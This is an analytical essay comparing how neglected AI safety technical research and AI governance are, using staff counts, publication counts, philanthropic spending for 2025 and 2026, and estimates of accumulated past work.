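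Comparing similar people from the two fields can show whether a counting rule treats them differently. If an engineer who, for commercial reasons, trains a model to refuse harmful requests counts, so should an official who enforces a safety-testing rule because it is her job. Excluding both also treats the fields alike, though it gives smaller totals.

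## Counting people and publications

In September 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people were working on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. His figures are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one. In 2022 he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. His *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* still seems to be the latest organisation-by-organisation count of the field.

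Taken at face value, these figures suggest that governance is slightly more neglected than alignment, since one more person would increase governance staff by 0.2% and technical staff by 0.17%. But that gap is small compared with the likely errors in both numbers.

### How McAleese counted

McAleese found organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He estimated each organisation's headcount from its team page, LinkedIn and published work, and called the result an intuitive guess. At many non-technical organisations he also had to guess what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. He estimated that 604 people worked at 67 active technical organisations and 500 at 49 non-technical ones. An earlier version of the post gave 620 people at 68 technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones.

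In the earlier version's tables, the largest technical employers are the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (50 people), Anthropic (40), METR (31) and Google DeepMind (30). More than half of the technical entries have five people or fewer. On the non-technical side, the European AI Office has 50 people and GovAI, a research centre, has 40.

Misjudging a big employer could change the total much more than overlooking a few three-person groups. One commenter was surprised by the low numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese replied that he had used research agendas and publications, and had included teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might be underestimating companies that had grown quickly, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI (15) and Meta (5) account for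 90 of the 620 people. If their real total were three times as high, the technical field would be about 30% bigger than estimated.

Readers also found that the technical list included Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. McAleese said he would remove the duplicate. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, said the center had about 18 technical FTEs rather than the 10 on the list. He added that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety.

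Commenters often complained that the counts for policy institutes were too high. When McAleese published *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* in 2022, one said that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology had well under 10 safety-focused researchers. The 2025 list includes 20. Counting broad institutes like this probably inflates the governance total, while leaving out academics and company staff lowers the technical total. If so, the technical field is larger relative to governance than 600 to 500 suggests. But another commenter pointed to a "gigantic literature" on AI governance in the social sciences, and most of the people writing it are probably missing from the list too.

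### Growth, and how many people are missing

In McAleese's models, technical staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, and non-technical staff by 30%. The second figure is odd because he fitted a straight line, which adds the same number of people every year and so has no constant percentage growth rate. Based on his totals for 2022 and 2025, technical staff grew by about 26% a year and non-technical staff by 71%. Some of that growth presumably comes from finding organisations he had missed the first time. He also noted that the number of researchers with an "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar had risen from 45 to more than 300.

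The models assume that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, so they count 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it opened. One commenter who had been around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worldwide were doing this kind of work then, while the model has about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. The assumption also hides hiring at existing organisations, since a team that grew from 5 people to 40 would add nothing to measured growth. The field has therefore probably grown faster than the models imply.

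Another commenter noticed that McAleese now estimated more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, whereas his 2022 post had estimated fewer than 50 for that year. His revisions to past years were consistently upward, as if he kept discovering people who had long been in the field. Judging by the size of those revisions, the commenter thought McAleese was probably still undercounting by 50–100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff in 2025.

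McAleese replied that he had added organisations and also changed the model. The old model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while the new one assumes constant staffing. That change would raise the 2016 figure even if he had found no new people, so the revisions are a poor guide to how many people are still missing. The list still seems likely to be an undercount, because its numbers for academic groups and companies both look too low.

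80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* also suggests that 1,100 may be too low. It estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, not all of them on power-seeking AI, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives the same rough figure. Growth since 2025 can't explain the difference, because at McAleese's rates his totals would have reached only about 730 and 650 by September 2026, or 1,400 altogether. 80,000 Hours must be including a lot of people he left out, but its single total doesn't help a donor choose between alignment and governance.

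Support staff could explain part of the gap. In an earlier estimate, 80,000 Hours put the number of people working directly on AI-related existential risk at around 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. It estimated that about three quarters of them did technical research. It also guessed, with much less confidence, that another 800 people worked in complementary roles, which would triple the total.

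Temporary staff also complicate headcounts. In 2025, 74 people took part in GovAI's full-time, three-month fellowships, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. That amounts to about 18.5 FTEs over the year, and a team page might list all, some or none of the fellows depending on when somebody looks.

### What the companies state

In 2024, Google DeepMind gave a rough size for its AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety teams, in reply to a reader of an update by its safety staff. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.) It said any figure between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. The range did not include people working on the safety of present-day systems. The teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 by the time of the reply.

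McAleese's figure of 30 for 2025 is at the bottom of the company's own range for 2024. If the teams had grown another 37% over the following year, they would have had between 41 and 69 people.

The boundaries are no clearer now. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe their AGI Safety and Alignment Team as the main group at Google DeepMind working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. *Google Deepmind*, a profile on a website that reviews technical safety research, lists several safety teams and working groups, including one on loss of control and one on "mitigations". The mitigations team bans accounts, trains models to refuse requests and makes them harder to trick. It belongs in the count only if the analyst includes misuse.

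The company's safety team has also said, in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, that people are by far its biggest resource bottleneck. This is more direct evidence about the value of one more researcher than a headcount is, because the team knows what work still needs doing. But the post is meant to attract applicants, so the team had a reason to emphasize how much difference they would make.

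McAleese's figures of 40 for Anthropic and 15 for OpenAI are an outsider's guesses. Asking the companies directly may not fill such gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, relies partly on a survey of the companies, but only five of the nine completed it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

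### Researchers and advocates

McAleese's 500 non-technical staff include researchers, officials, campaigners and forecasters. In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who led an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, estimated that the US had 202.5 FTE governance researchers and 55.75 FTE governance advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

Green-Lowe classified people as researchers or advocates using websites and LinkedIn, mostly by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations associates as advocates. He split managers' time according to what their staff did, and divided support staff in proportion to each organisation's work. He made a snap judgment from each person's biography about whether they worked on AI governance at all. He also left out people who seemed to think companies should make every decision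 about AI for themselves.

He excluded government employees, because they aren't supposed to advocate for particular policies, and most professors, because he presumed they focused on teaching and pure scholarship. He also excluded technical alignment researchers and anyone at an institution focused on field-building, recruiting, fundraising or conferences. He left out his own organisation's ten staff because most of AI safety's institutional donors had refused to fund the organisation, and he expected its staff to need jobs in other fields soon.

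Counting Green-Lowe's ten excluded colleagues as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Epoch AI mainly studies trends in AI, and counting its 22 excluded staff as researchers would raise the ratio to about 4.0. Green-Lowe was confident that the true ratio under his own rules was between 3 and 4.

Several organisations appear in both his post and McAleese's, and the two men treated them quite differently:

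| | McAleese | Green-Lowe |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 19 technical staff | 20 governance researchers, outside his US total |
| Epoch AI | 5 technical and 20 non-technical staff | 22 staff, left out |
| GovAI | 40 non-technical staff | 32 research positions, outside his US total |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 5 non-technical staff | 12 research positions, outside his US total |
| Government staff | Included at some agencies | Left out |
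| Field-building groups | Some included | Left out |

Apollo Research tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, so it is one of the evaluators that could reasonably be counted in either field. In McAleese's list, moving Apollo and METR from technical to non-technical work would bring the two fields almost level, at about 554 and 550. Also counting evaluation work at the UK AI Security Institute and the companies as governance could easily make governance the larger field.

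Green-Lowe didn't publish his list of people and organisations, so readers can't check his count for errors like the duplicated row and the undercounted academic group in McAleese's published list. He explained that many people in AI policy value discretion. Some organisations prefer to look like mainstream think tanks, and others want to avoid attacks from politicians. Green-Lowe thought this was misguided, but he worried that publishing the list would start an argument about privacy and distract from his main point. He offered to share it privately with people who had a legitimate reason to see it.

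Even a rough split by function is useful, because a total for governance can hide a shortage in one function. One more advocate would increase the number of US advocates by 1.8%, while one more researcher would increase the number of researchers by 0.5%. Green-Lowe argued that the extra advocate would also be much more valuable, because governance research does most of its good by making advocates more effective. He compared researchers to surveyors on a building site, who are worth having full time on a crew of 1,000 but probably not on a crew of two.

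Suppose political influence equals the number of advocates multiplied by how effective each one is. Another advocate of average ability would increase influence by 1.8%. To match that, a new researcher would have to make all the existing advocates 1.8% more effective, even though 202.5 researchers are already trying to help them. Each 1% increase in the number of researchers would therefore have to make advocates about 3.6% more effective. This seems implausible unless the new researcher chooses much more useful topics than existing researchers do.

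But research can also influence people without an advocate's help. GovAI reports a growing number of requests for expert input from government bodies writing policy and from AI companies writing their own safety rules. Researchers also do some advocacy themselves, which Green-Lowe tried to allow for by assuming that they all spent 10% of their time on it and were half as effective as full-time advocates. He still got a ratio of almost three to one. He had an interest in the result, since he ran an advocacy group that donors had turned down. His case for more advocates is plausible, but it depends much more on the claim that research works mainly through advocates than on the exact ratio.

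The published data make it harder to divide the technical field by research area. McAleese put each organisation in one category, and he counted about 122 people in interpretability and only 11 in AI control. He put all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability and all 30 of Google DeepMind's under miscellaneous research, although *Google Deepmind* lists control research as part of the company's loss-of-control work. The figure of 11 therefore depends on how he labelled employers, rather than on what each person worked on.

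### Counting papers instead

Counting papers avoids some of these problems, because it can include safety research by academics who belong to no safety organisation, and anyone can look up a paper's author and date. Strauss and colleagues used this approach to compare five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington).

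They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers on generative AI with an author at one of these institutions. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic and omits papers that companies publish only on their own websites, so they also collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out the papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They counted 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, of which 1,178 were on safety and reliability.

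The total of 9,439 generative AI papers may be wrong. The breakdown lists 6,104 from universities and 2,157 from companies, which adds up to 8,261. The difference of 1,178 is exactly the number of safety papers, so either the breakdown leaves them out or the total counts them twice. Safety's share is 12.5% in the first case and 14.3% in the second.

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers also credited each institution with a fraction of each paper, based on its share of the authors. By this count, the universities produced 3,578 generative AI papers and the companies produced 1,527. Papers on safety and reliability made up 12% of the universities' total and 16% of the companies'.

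The universities published more papers than the companies, but the companies' papers were cited more often, with 119,845 citations to 78,858 across all generative AI research. For safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. Citations are a poor measure of effort, though, because a few famous papers can dominate the total. The data seem to omit about 13,000 citations of a 2022 OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would increase OpenAI's total by almost three quarters.

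Companies can also do more work while publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall in Google DeepMind's generative AI publications between 2023 and 2024. They cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons, and note its shift towards building products. DeepMind's AGI safety teams were growing by more than a third a year at the time. In 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that their team now focused more on getting its work into production. An engineer who adds a safeguard to a product used by millions of people may have nothing to publish.

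A newer study by Silva (2026) found that safety's share of accepted conference papers grew between 2020 and 2025 at a rate equivalent to about 67% a year, about three times the growth rate in McAleese's model of technical staff. The constant-staffing assumption and academics who moved into safety without joining a safety organisation may each explain some of the difference. Researchers may also have started describing work they would have done anyway in terms of safety.

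More papers don't necessarily mean more progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that the standardised data needed to track progress over time doesn't exist for explainability, which overlaps with interpretability.

Publication counts are much less useful for governance. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms about disclosure, audits and standards, which are central to AI regulation. They found the equivalent of 15 university papers and 7 company papers, less than half a percent of the total. Technical safety looks about a hundred times as large as governance when measured by Silva's safety papers, compared with 1.2 times as large by McAleese's headcount.

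Governance staff do much of their work in conversation. In December 2024 Green-Lowe met at least five congressional offices that were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Telling them might have helped change the law, but a database of papers would not record it. He suggested that researchers who believe they are influencing policy should ask which officials they have spoken to that month and what those officials will now do differently. Nobody publishes those answers for the whole field, so staff lists are still a better guide than publication counts to how many people work on governance.

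## Counting annual spending

Philanthropists gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1.85 billion in 2026, based on the funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, a grantmaking platform, last updated the bulletin on 1 November 2026. "AI safety" here includes governance and training as well as technical research. An extra $1 million would have added 0.18% to giving in 2025 but adds only 0.05% in 2026, so by this measure the field became less than a third as neglected in one year.

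In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world was spending $10 million to $50 million a year on reducing AI risk. In a 2023 survey of funders, McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy made about $46 million in AI safety grants that year and that companies spent about $32 million on their own safety teams.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
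| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund | $0 | $45 million |
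| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

### Why the totals are rough

Some money appears twice because funders give to each other. AISTOF made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, and both probably include that money in their figures. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the five smaller funders, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that itself expects to give away $11 million. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, is also putting $29 million into SFF's main 2026 round and about $5 million into Lightcone Commons. Even if all this money were counted twice, removing the duplicates would cut the 2026 total by only about $50 million, or less than 3%.

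Guesswork is a bigger problem. Manifund bases its $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation on $130 million of grants that the foundation was finalising in June and still hadn't listed by November. The $200 million for Longview comes from recruitment material that Longview has since taken down. The bulletin's $40 million forecast for AISTOF is based on private communications, while the estimate in Manifund's own grant database, Trace, is $25 million.

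Several figures also include money for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns each organisation that SFF recommended for funding to one or two causes, based on its website. AI accounted for about $29.4 million of the $34.2 million total. Macroscopic's $100 million for 2026 is the most it plans to give across all its areas, which include animal welfare.

Other funders are missing altogether. Astralis has no 2025 figure, although it raised and gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Manifund's table leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which made $7.1 million of grants in 2025. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the expert forum that warned about biological misuse. Packard isn't an AI safety funder, so a list of such funders would miss it. Foundations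 like Packard may be funding more governance work, since they already pay for work on democracy and international cooperation.

### Coefficient Giving's numbers

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, so an error in its figures would affect the totals much more than an error in any other funder's. Manifund calculated Coefficient's 2025 figure of $409 million by adding up public grants from two of its funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund made 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly, made 43 worth $85.0 million.

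Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, $27 million more than the public total for the whole AI fund. But the fund also pays for governance, according to *Event Recap*, Ohio State's summary of funding opportunities for its staff. If, say, $30 million of the fund's public grants went to governance, only about $294 million would be comparable with the $351 million, and the gap would be $57 million.

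Coefficient Giving probably hasn't published all its grants. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than 200 grants for technical safety alone, apparently all in 2025, but the public list for its entire AI fund has only 189. Coefficient has also announced 2026 grants of $160 million for the new alignment research organisation Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, but Manifund found none of them in the database. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, more than the $287 million in public grants that Manifund found in both funds for 2026 so far.

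How grants are categorized and dated could also explain some of the gap. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, a copy of one grant record, lists about $1 million for training alignment engineers under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Someone who looked only at the AI fund would miss this grant, although it is clearly for AI safety. Coefficient also seems to change the dates or categories of grants after publishing them. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million.

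The $1 billion for 2026 is uncertain for a different reason. Manifund's profile of Coefficient describes it as money for catastrophic risks generally, which would include pandemics. But *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), which is Manifund's source, gives the figure for AI grants alone. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient, expected about $1 billion of them from Good Ventures, the foundation Moskovitz started with Cari Tuna, and more from other donors Coefficient advises. The September post also gives a forecast of over $1 billion, for technical safety, security and field-building, and counts biosecurity separately. If governance is also separate, Coefficient's AI total will be higher than the bulletin's.

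As recently as March, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

A reasonable range for 2025 is $500 million to $620 million. The low estimate uses Coefficient's own figure of $351 million instead of Manifund's $409 million and excludes SFF's non-AI grants. The high estimate keeps the $409 million and adds the $27 million gap, the Future of Life Institute's grants and a guess of $20 million for Astralis. The 2026 total would be about $1.6 billion if the OpenAI Foundation and Longview gave only half of what Manifund expects and all the possible double counting were real. It could exceed $1.85 billion if Coefficient's governance grants are in addition to its $1 billion.

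### Splitting the money between technical work and governance

Public records don't show how much went to each kind of work. Coefficient puts both into one AI fund and files some relevant grants elsewhere. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI* lists $3.0 million for GovAI, a governance research centre, under "Global Catastrophic Risks", and Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* lists $4.1 million over two years under the same heading. It also isn't obvious which kind of work Epoch's grant should count toward.

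A single grant can also cover several kinds of work. In September 2025, Coefficient gave the nonprofit FAR.AI $28.7 million over three years for research and field-building, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). Coefficient's call for governance projects, *Request for Proposals*, invites work on technical AI governance, so a governance grant might pay engineers. Jaan Tallinn, the original funder of SFF, wants the fund to support liability laws, off-switches and hardware-level controls on AI.

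Trace sorts grants by cause. *Announcing Trace* describes a database of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding and more than 4,500 grants. By November, the database had grown to $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. But Manifund warns that AI did most of the sorting and may have made mistakes, and that some of the fund totals are guesses.

A rough split is still possible for 2025. Coefficient gave $157 million to technical safety, up from $46 million in 2024, and Schmidt Sciences, another foundation, gave $10 million to academic research projects. In total, $167 million clearly went to technical work.

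Much less money clearly went to governance. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records $11.5 million over two years for that think tank. Adding GovAI's $3.0 million gives $14.5 million, which is almost certainly too low because it covers only two recipients. A more generous estimate assumes that the $409 million in Coefficient's two funds includes all of the $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building. That leaves $58 million, which could all have gone to governance. The true figure could be higher if some of the $351 million is missing from the public lists, or lower if some of the $58 million went to risks other than AI.

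SFF's AI grants and the giving of Longview, Macroscopic, AISTOF, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund total about $142 million. None of these funders publishes how much goes to governance, so the table counts a quarter, half or three quarters of that money as governance spending, combined with a low, middle or high figure for Coefficient's governance grants.

| | Technical | Governance | Technical dollars per governance dollar |
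|---|---|---|---|
| Low governance share | $274 million | $50 million | 5.5 |
| Middle | $238 million | $107 million | 2.2 |
| High governance share | $203 million | $165 million | 1.2 |

Technical work probably got about twice as much philanthropic money as governance in 2025, but the two might have got almost equal amounts, or technical work might have got five times as much. The claim that technical work got more is therefore more believable than any estimate of how much more.

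Whether technical work or governance receives more money depends on how security and field-building are classified. The table leaves out $194 million for these, which is Coefficient's $351 million minus its $157 million for technical safety. Adding all of it to technical work would raise the middle ratio of technical to governance spending to 4, while adding it all to governance would give governance more money than technical work. Neither is realistic, since field-building trains people for both, but the $194 million is more than the middle estimate for all governance work.

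Technical safety's share of Coefficient's spending on technical safety, security and field-building rose from 27% of $168 million in 2024 to 45% of $351 million in 2025. The grants to Resolution and Redwood suggest that technical work received much more money in 2026. Governance funding has also grown. Astralis, which funds both safety and governance work with a focus on international cooperation in Asia and capacity in Europe, plans to give $100 million in 2026. That is about as much as the middle estimate for all governance giving in 2025.

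### What the philanthropic totals leave out

The biggest omission is probably safety work that AI companies pay for themselves. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't seem to publish an annual figure for it. If they did, the number would depend on whether it included work such as refusal training.

Companies do announce what they give to outsiders. Mercor, which runs a platform for hiring experts, has committed $5 million to safety research, partly as those experts' time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started a fund of more than $10 million in 2023 and gave out most of it in 2024 and 2025. These sums are far smaller than Coefficient's, and they are very little help in estimating what companies spend internally.

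Governments also pay for research. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, roughly $35 million. Its backers include AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Nobody has published how much each contributed, so an analyst can't simply add the full amount to the philanthropic total.

In the US, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Its one-year awards are about $1.5 million each. Manifund gives no total budget for the programme, but ten awards would cost about $15 million, more than Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety in 2025. Both programmes fund mostly technical work, so leaving them out makes technical research look more neglected than it is. Leaving out the budgets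 of public bodies that oversee AI makes governance work look more neglected too.

Some support comes as computing power instead of cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed compute that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year, more than any funder in the bulletin except Coefficient and Longview gave in 2025. Counting it as $50 million in cash would be a mistake, because a lab can't pay salaries with compute, and the compute might be worth less to researchers than NVIDIA's valuation, especially if they would have spent a cash grant on something else.

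Grants can also pay for compute, and when they do, the philanthropic total already includes it. If two labs ran the same experiments on the same kind of chips, one with a grant from Coefficient and the other with donated machines, only the first lab's compute would add to that total.

### Why dollars and people disagree

The field looks much less neglected in dollars than in people. McAleese's 1,100 FTEs would score about 6 on the 80,000 Hours crowdedness scale, but $1.85 billion scores about 3.5. Dividing the 2025 giving by McAleese's headcount gives about $515,000 per person, compared with the $100,000 used in the scale, even though that headcount includes people whom companies and governments pay.

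Pay is one reason annual spending can be a misleading measure of neglectedness. Coefficient Giving says some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company. It now encourages the groups it funds to ask for larger budgets to offer higher salaries. If every nonprofit doubled salaries to keep its present staff, spending would jump and the field would look less neglected, even if nobody did more research.

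High pay also means that a small number of company staff could add a lot to total spending. If the 90 technical staff whom McAleese counted at four AI companies each cost $1 million a year, a figure used only for illustration, they would add $90 million to annual spending, excluding compute.

Some spending doesn't go to expensive researchers. BlueDot's 95 grants for people switching to full-time careers in AI safety or biosecurity averaged about $59,000, and its 1,181 "rapid grants" averaged about $3,000. BlueDot is also building a San Francisco campus for more than 200 people. Some of this money will lead to more researchers later, but it doesn't correspond to a year of anyone's work now.

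Compute is the other obvious reason spending per person varies, and it mostly affects technical work. Someone testing large models may need a lot of chips, while a theorist needs little beyond a salary and a desk. In older tax returns, total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its theoretical work, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on models. Compute probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Redwood's new funding of more than $35 million a year could support 100 people at $350,000 each or 35 at $1 million each, depending largely on pay and compute.

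Funding can also be available before there are people to spend it. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Muehlhauser, who works there, says Coefficient is also short of people to vet grants, and that each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. A commenter on his post doubted this because he could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want money from other donors, some could use more but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and others are waiting for someone to review them. Only the last group would get more money if Coefficient hired another grantmaker.

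### What a million dollars buys in each field

Dividing the spending split above by McAleese's counts gives a very rough cost per person. The counts include about 480 technical FTEs without the four companies and the UK AI Security Institute, and about 440 governance FTEs without the European AI Office. The middle split gives about $500,000 per technical FTE and $240,000 per governance FTE. The low and high splits give ranges of $420,000 to $570,000 for technical work and $110,000 to $370,000 for governance.

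These figures are probably too high as annual costs, because the totals count multi-year grants in full in the year they were awarded. Leaving out security and field-building grants may make the figures too low, since those grants pay some of the same people. Coefficient's grant to Epoch provides a partial check. It is worth $68 million over three years, or $22.7 million a year, while Epoch roughly triples its capacity. If that means growing from about 25 people to 75, the grant comes to about $300,000 per person each year, which is between the two middle estimates.

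Based on the middle figures, $1 million supports about two people in technical work or four in governance. Donating that amount would increase philanthropic spending on governance by about 0.9% or on technical work by about 0.4%, so governance looks roughly twice as neglected to a donor. The two fields look almost equally neglected to a job-seeker, because one more person would add 0.23% to the governance staff in this count or 0.21% to the technical staff.

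However, if experienced policy people are hard to find, the donor's next $1 million might just raise the pay of existing governance staff instead of adding four more. A technical lab short of chips could use the money to start a bigger experiment the same week, without hiring anyone.

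## Accumulated work versus current effort

This year's staff and spending measure a field's current effort, but not the work already done. Two fields might each have 500 people, but if everyone in the first started last year and people have worked in the second for twenty years, most of the good ideas in the second may have already been tried.

A flow is an amount per unit of time, and a stock is an amount that has built up by a given date. *The Tragedy of Overshoots* (Moxnes, 2012) illustrates stocks and flows with a person filling a glass through a funnel. The person controls the tap, and the amount of water in the funnel affects how fast the glass fills. In a research field, hiring is the tap, the staff are the water in the funnel, and finished work is the water in the glass. If hiring stops, finished work keeps accumulating for as long as there are staff.

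A headcount is strictly a stock of people, but it also measures the flow of work, because 500 full-time staff supply 500 person-years of labour a year. The stock of labour is the total person-years worked so far. The stock of knowledge is whatever people can still use from that labour, such as methods, results, draft laws and an understanding of how an agency works.

### What the diminishing-returns argument needs

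The EA Forum's *Neglectedness* page and 80,000 Hours both define neglectedness by current resources (a flow). But the argument that people take the best opportunities first is mostly a reason to count accumulated work (the stock). If ten researchers solved a field's easy problems in 2018 and then all retired, nobody would be working on it today, but the easy problems would still be solved.

Current effort matters more when new opportunities keep appearing. 80,000 Hours uses childhood immunisation as an example of a crowded cause because governments and foundations already pursue it vigorously. Children are born every year, so vaccinating last year's babies doesn't use up this year's opportunities. A new donor needs to know how many of this year's babies other people will reach.

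Current effort also matters when there is a limit to how much people can do at once. Suppose a company gives outside evaluators two weeks to test a model before release. If forty people are already testing it, the forty-first will probably repeat somebody's work. Evaluators will get another two weeks with the next model, however many people tested the last one. Officials consulting on a draft rule can likewise read only so many submissions before the deadline.

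Most work on AI risk has both features, so neither measure is always right. Cotton-Barratt's 2014 derivation used both.

### Estimating past work

If a field has grown at a steady annual rate g, its past work is:

past person-years = current full-time staff / ln(1 + g)

The stock of accumulated work is the sum of the staff at every earlier date, with the number of staff shrinking by a factor of 1 + g for each year further back, where g is the annual growth rate. For the same current staff, faster growth means a smaller stock, because more of them joined recently.

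McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives 604 technical FTEs with growth of 21% a year, and 500 governance FTEs with growth of 30%. The formula then gives:

- Technical: 604 / ln(1.21) ≈ 3,170 person-years
- Governance: 500 / ln(1.30) ≈ 1,910 person-years

Technical work has 1.2 times as many people as governance work but 1.7 times as much past work, so governance looks more neglected when measured by past work than by current staff. Past technical work equals 5.2 years of work by the field's current staff, while the figure for governance is 3.8 years. If both fields had grown at the same rate, both measures would give the same ratio between them.

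These figures are only an illustration, because McAleese fitted a straight line to the governance series and assumed past staffing. Other assumptions about the past give very different answers:

| Assumed history | Technical person-years | Governance person-years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 21% and 30% | 3,170 | 1,910 | 1.7 |
| Steady growth of 26% and 71%, the rates implied by his 2022 and 2025 totals | 2,610 | 930 | 2.8 |
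| Every organisation always had its present staff | 2,710 | 2,380 | 1.1 |
| Every organisation began with one person and grew in a straight line | 1,530 | 1,290 | 1.2 |
| Steady 21% growth for technical work, a straight line from zero in 2010 for governance | 3,170 | 3,750 | 0.8 |

The two rows about organisations count from 2010 and use the founding dates and staff numbers in McAleese's published tables. They are probably the most trustworthy rows because those dates are real. By these estimates, the technical field has 1.1 or 1.2 times as much past work as governance, which is about the same as its lead in current staff.

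The founding dates also give reason to doubt that governance is the younger field. Organisations founded before 2020 employ about 43% of the governance staff in the tables but only 18% of the technical staff. One commenter thought governance had been growing more slowly than technical work, even over the last three years. But assuming straight-line growth from zero probably overstates past governance work, because McAleese's graphs show growth speeding up around 2023.

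Founding dates can also be misleading. Google DeepMind accounts for 450 of the 2,710 technical person-years because the calculation assumes it has had 30 safety staff since 2010. The Future of Humanity Institute and the technical side of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) closed in 2024, so they add nothing to current technical effort, but they account for about a tenth of the past work in the same row.

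### When governance might overtake technical work

If technical staff keep growing by 21% a year and governance staff by 30%, the governance headcount will catch up after:

ln(604 / 500) / ln(1.30 / 1.21) ≈ 2.6 years

Counting from September 2025, technical work and governance would each have about 1,000 people in spring 2028. After that, technical work would look more neglected if measured by current staff, even though it would already have about 5,200 past person-years at that point, compared with 3,800 for governance. Governance wouldn't catch up in past person-years until late 2032, so the two measures would rank the fields in opposite orders for more than four years.

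This is also an illustration, and the date depends heavily on the growth rates. If technical work grew by 26% a year and governance by 71%, governance would have overtaken technical work by spring 2026. If governance instead kept adding 33 people a year, as it does under straight-line growth from zero, it would never catch up with a technical field growing by 21% a year.

### Work that goes out of date

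Some past work becomes less useful as AI systems change. In 2022 and 2023, interpretability researchers worked out how GPT-2, a language model from 2019, performs a few simple tasks. A diagram of GPT-2's internal parts is of little use for studying much newer models, although some of the techniques used to produce it may still help. A theorem stays true as models change, but it may turn out to describe systems that nobody builds.

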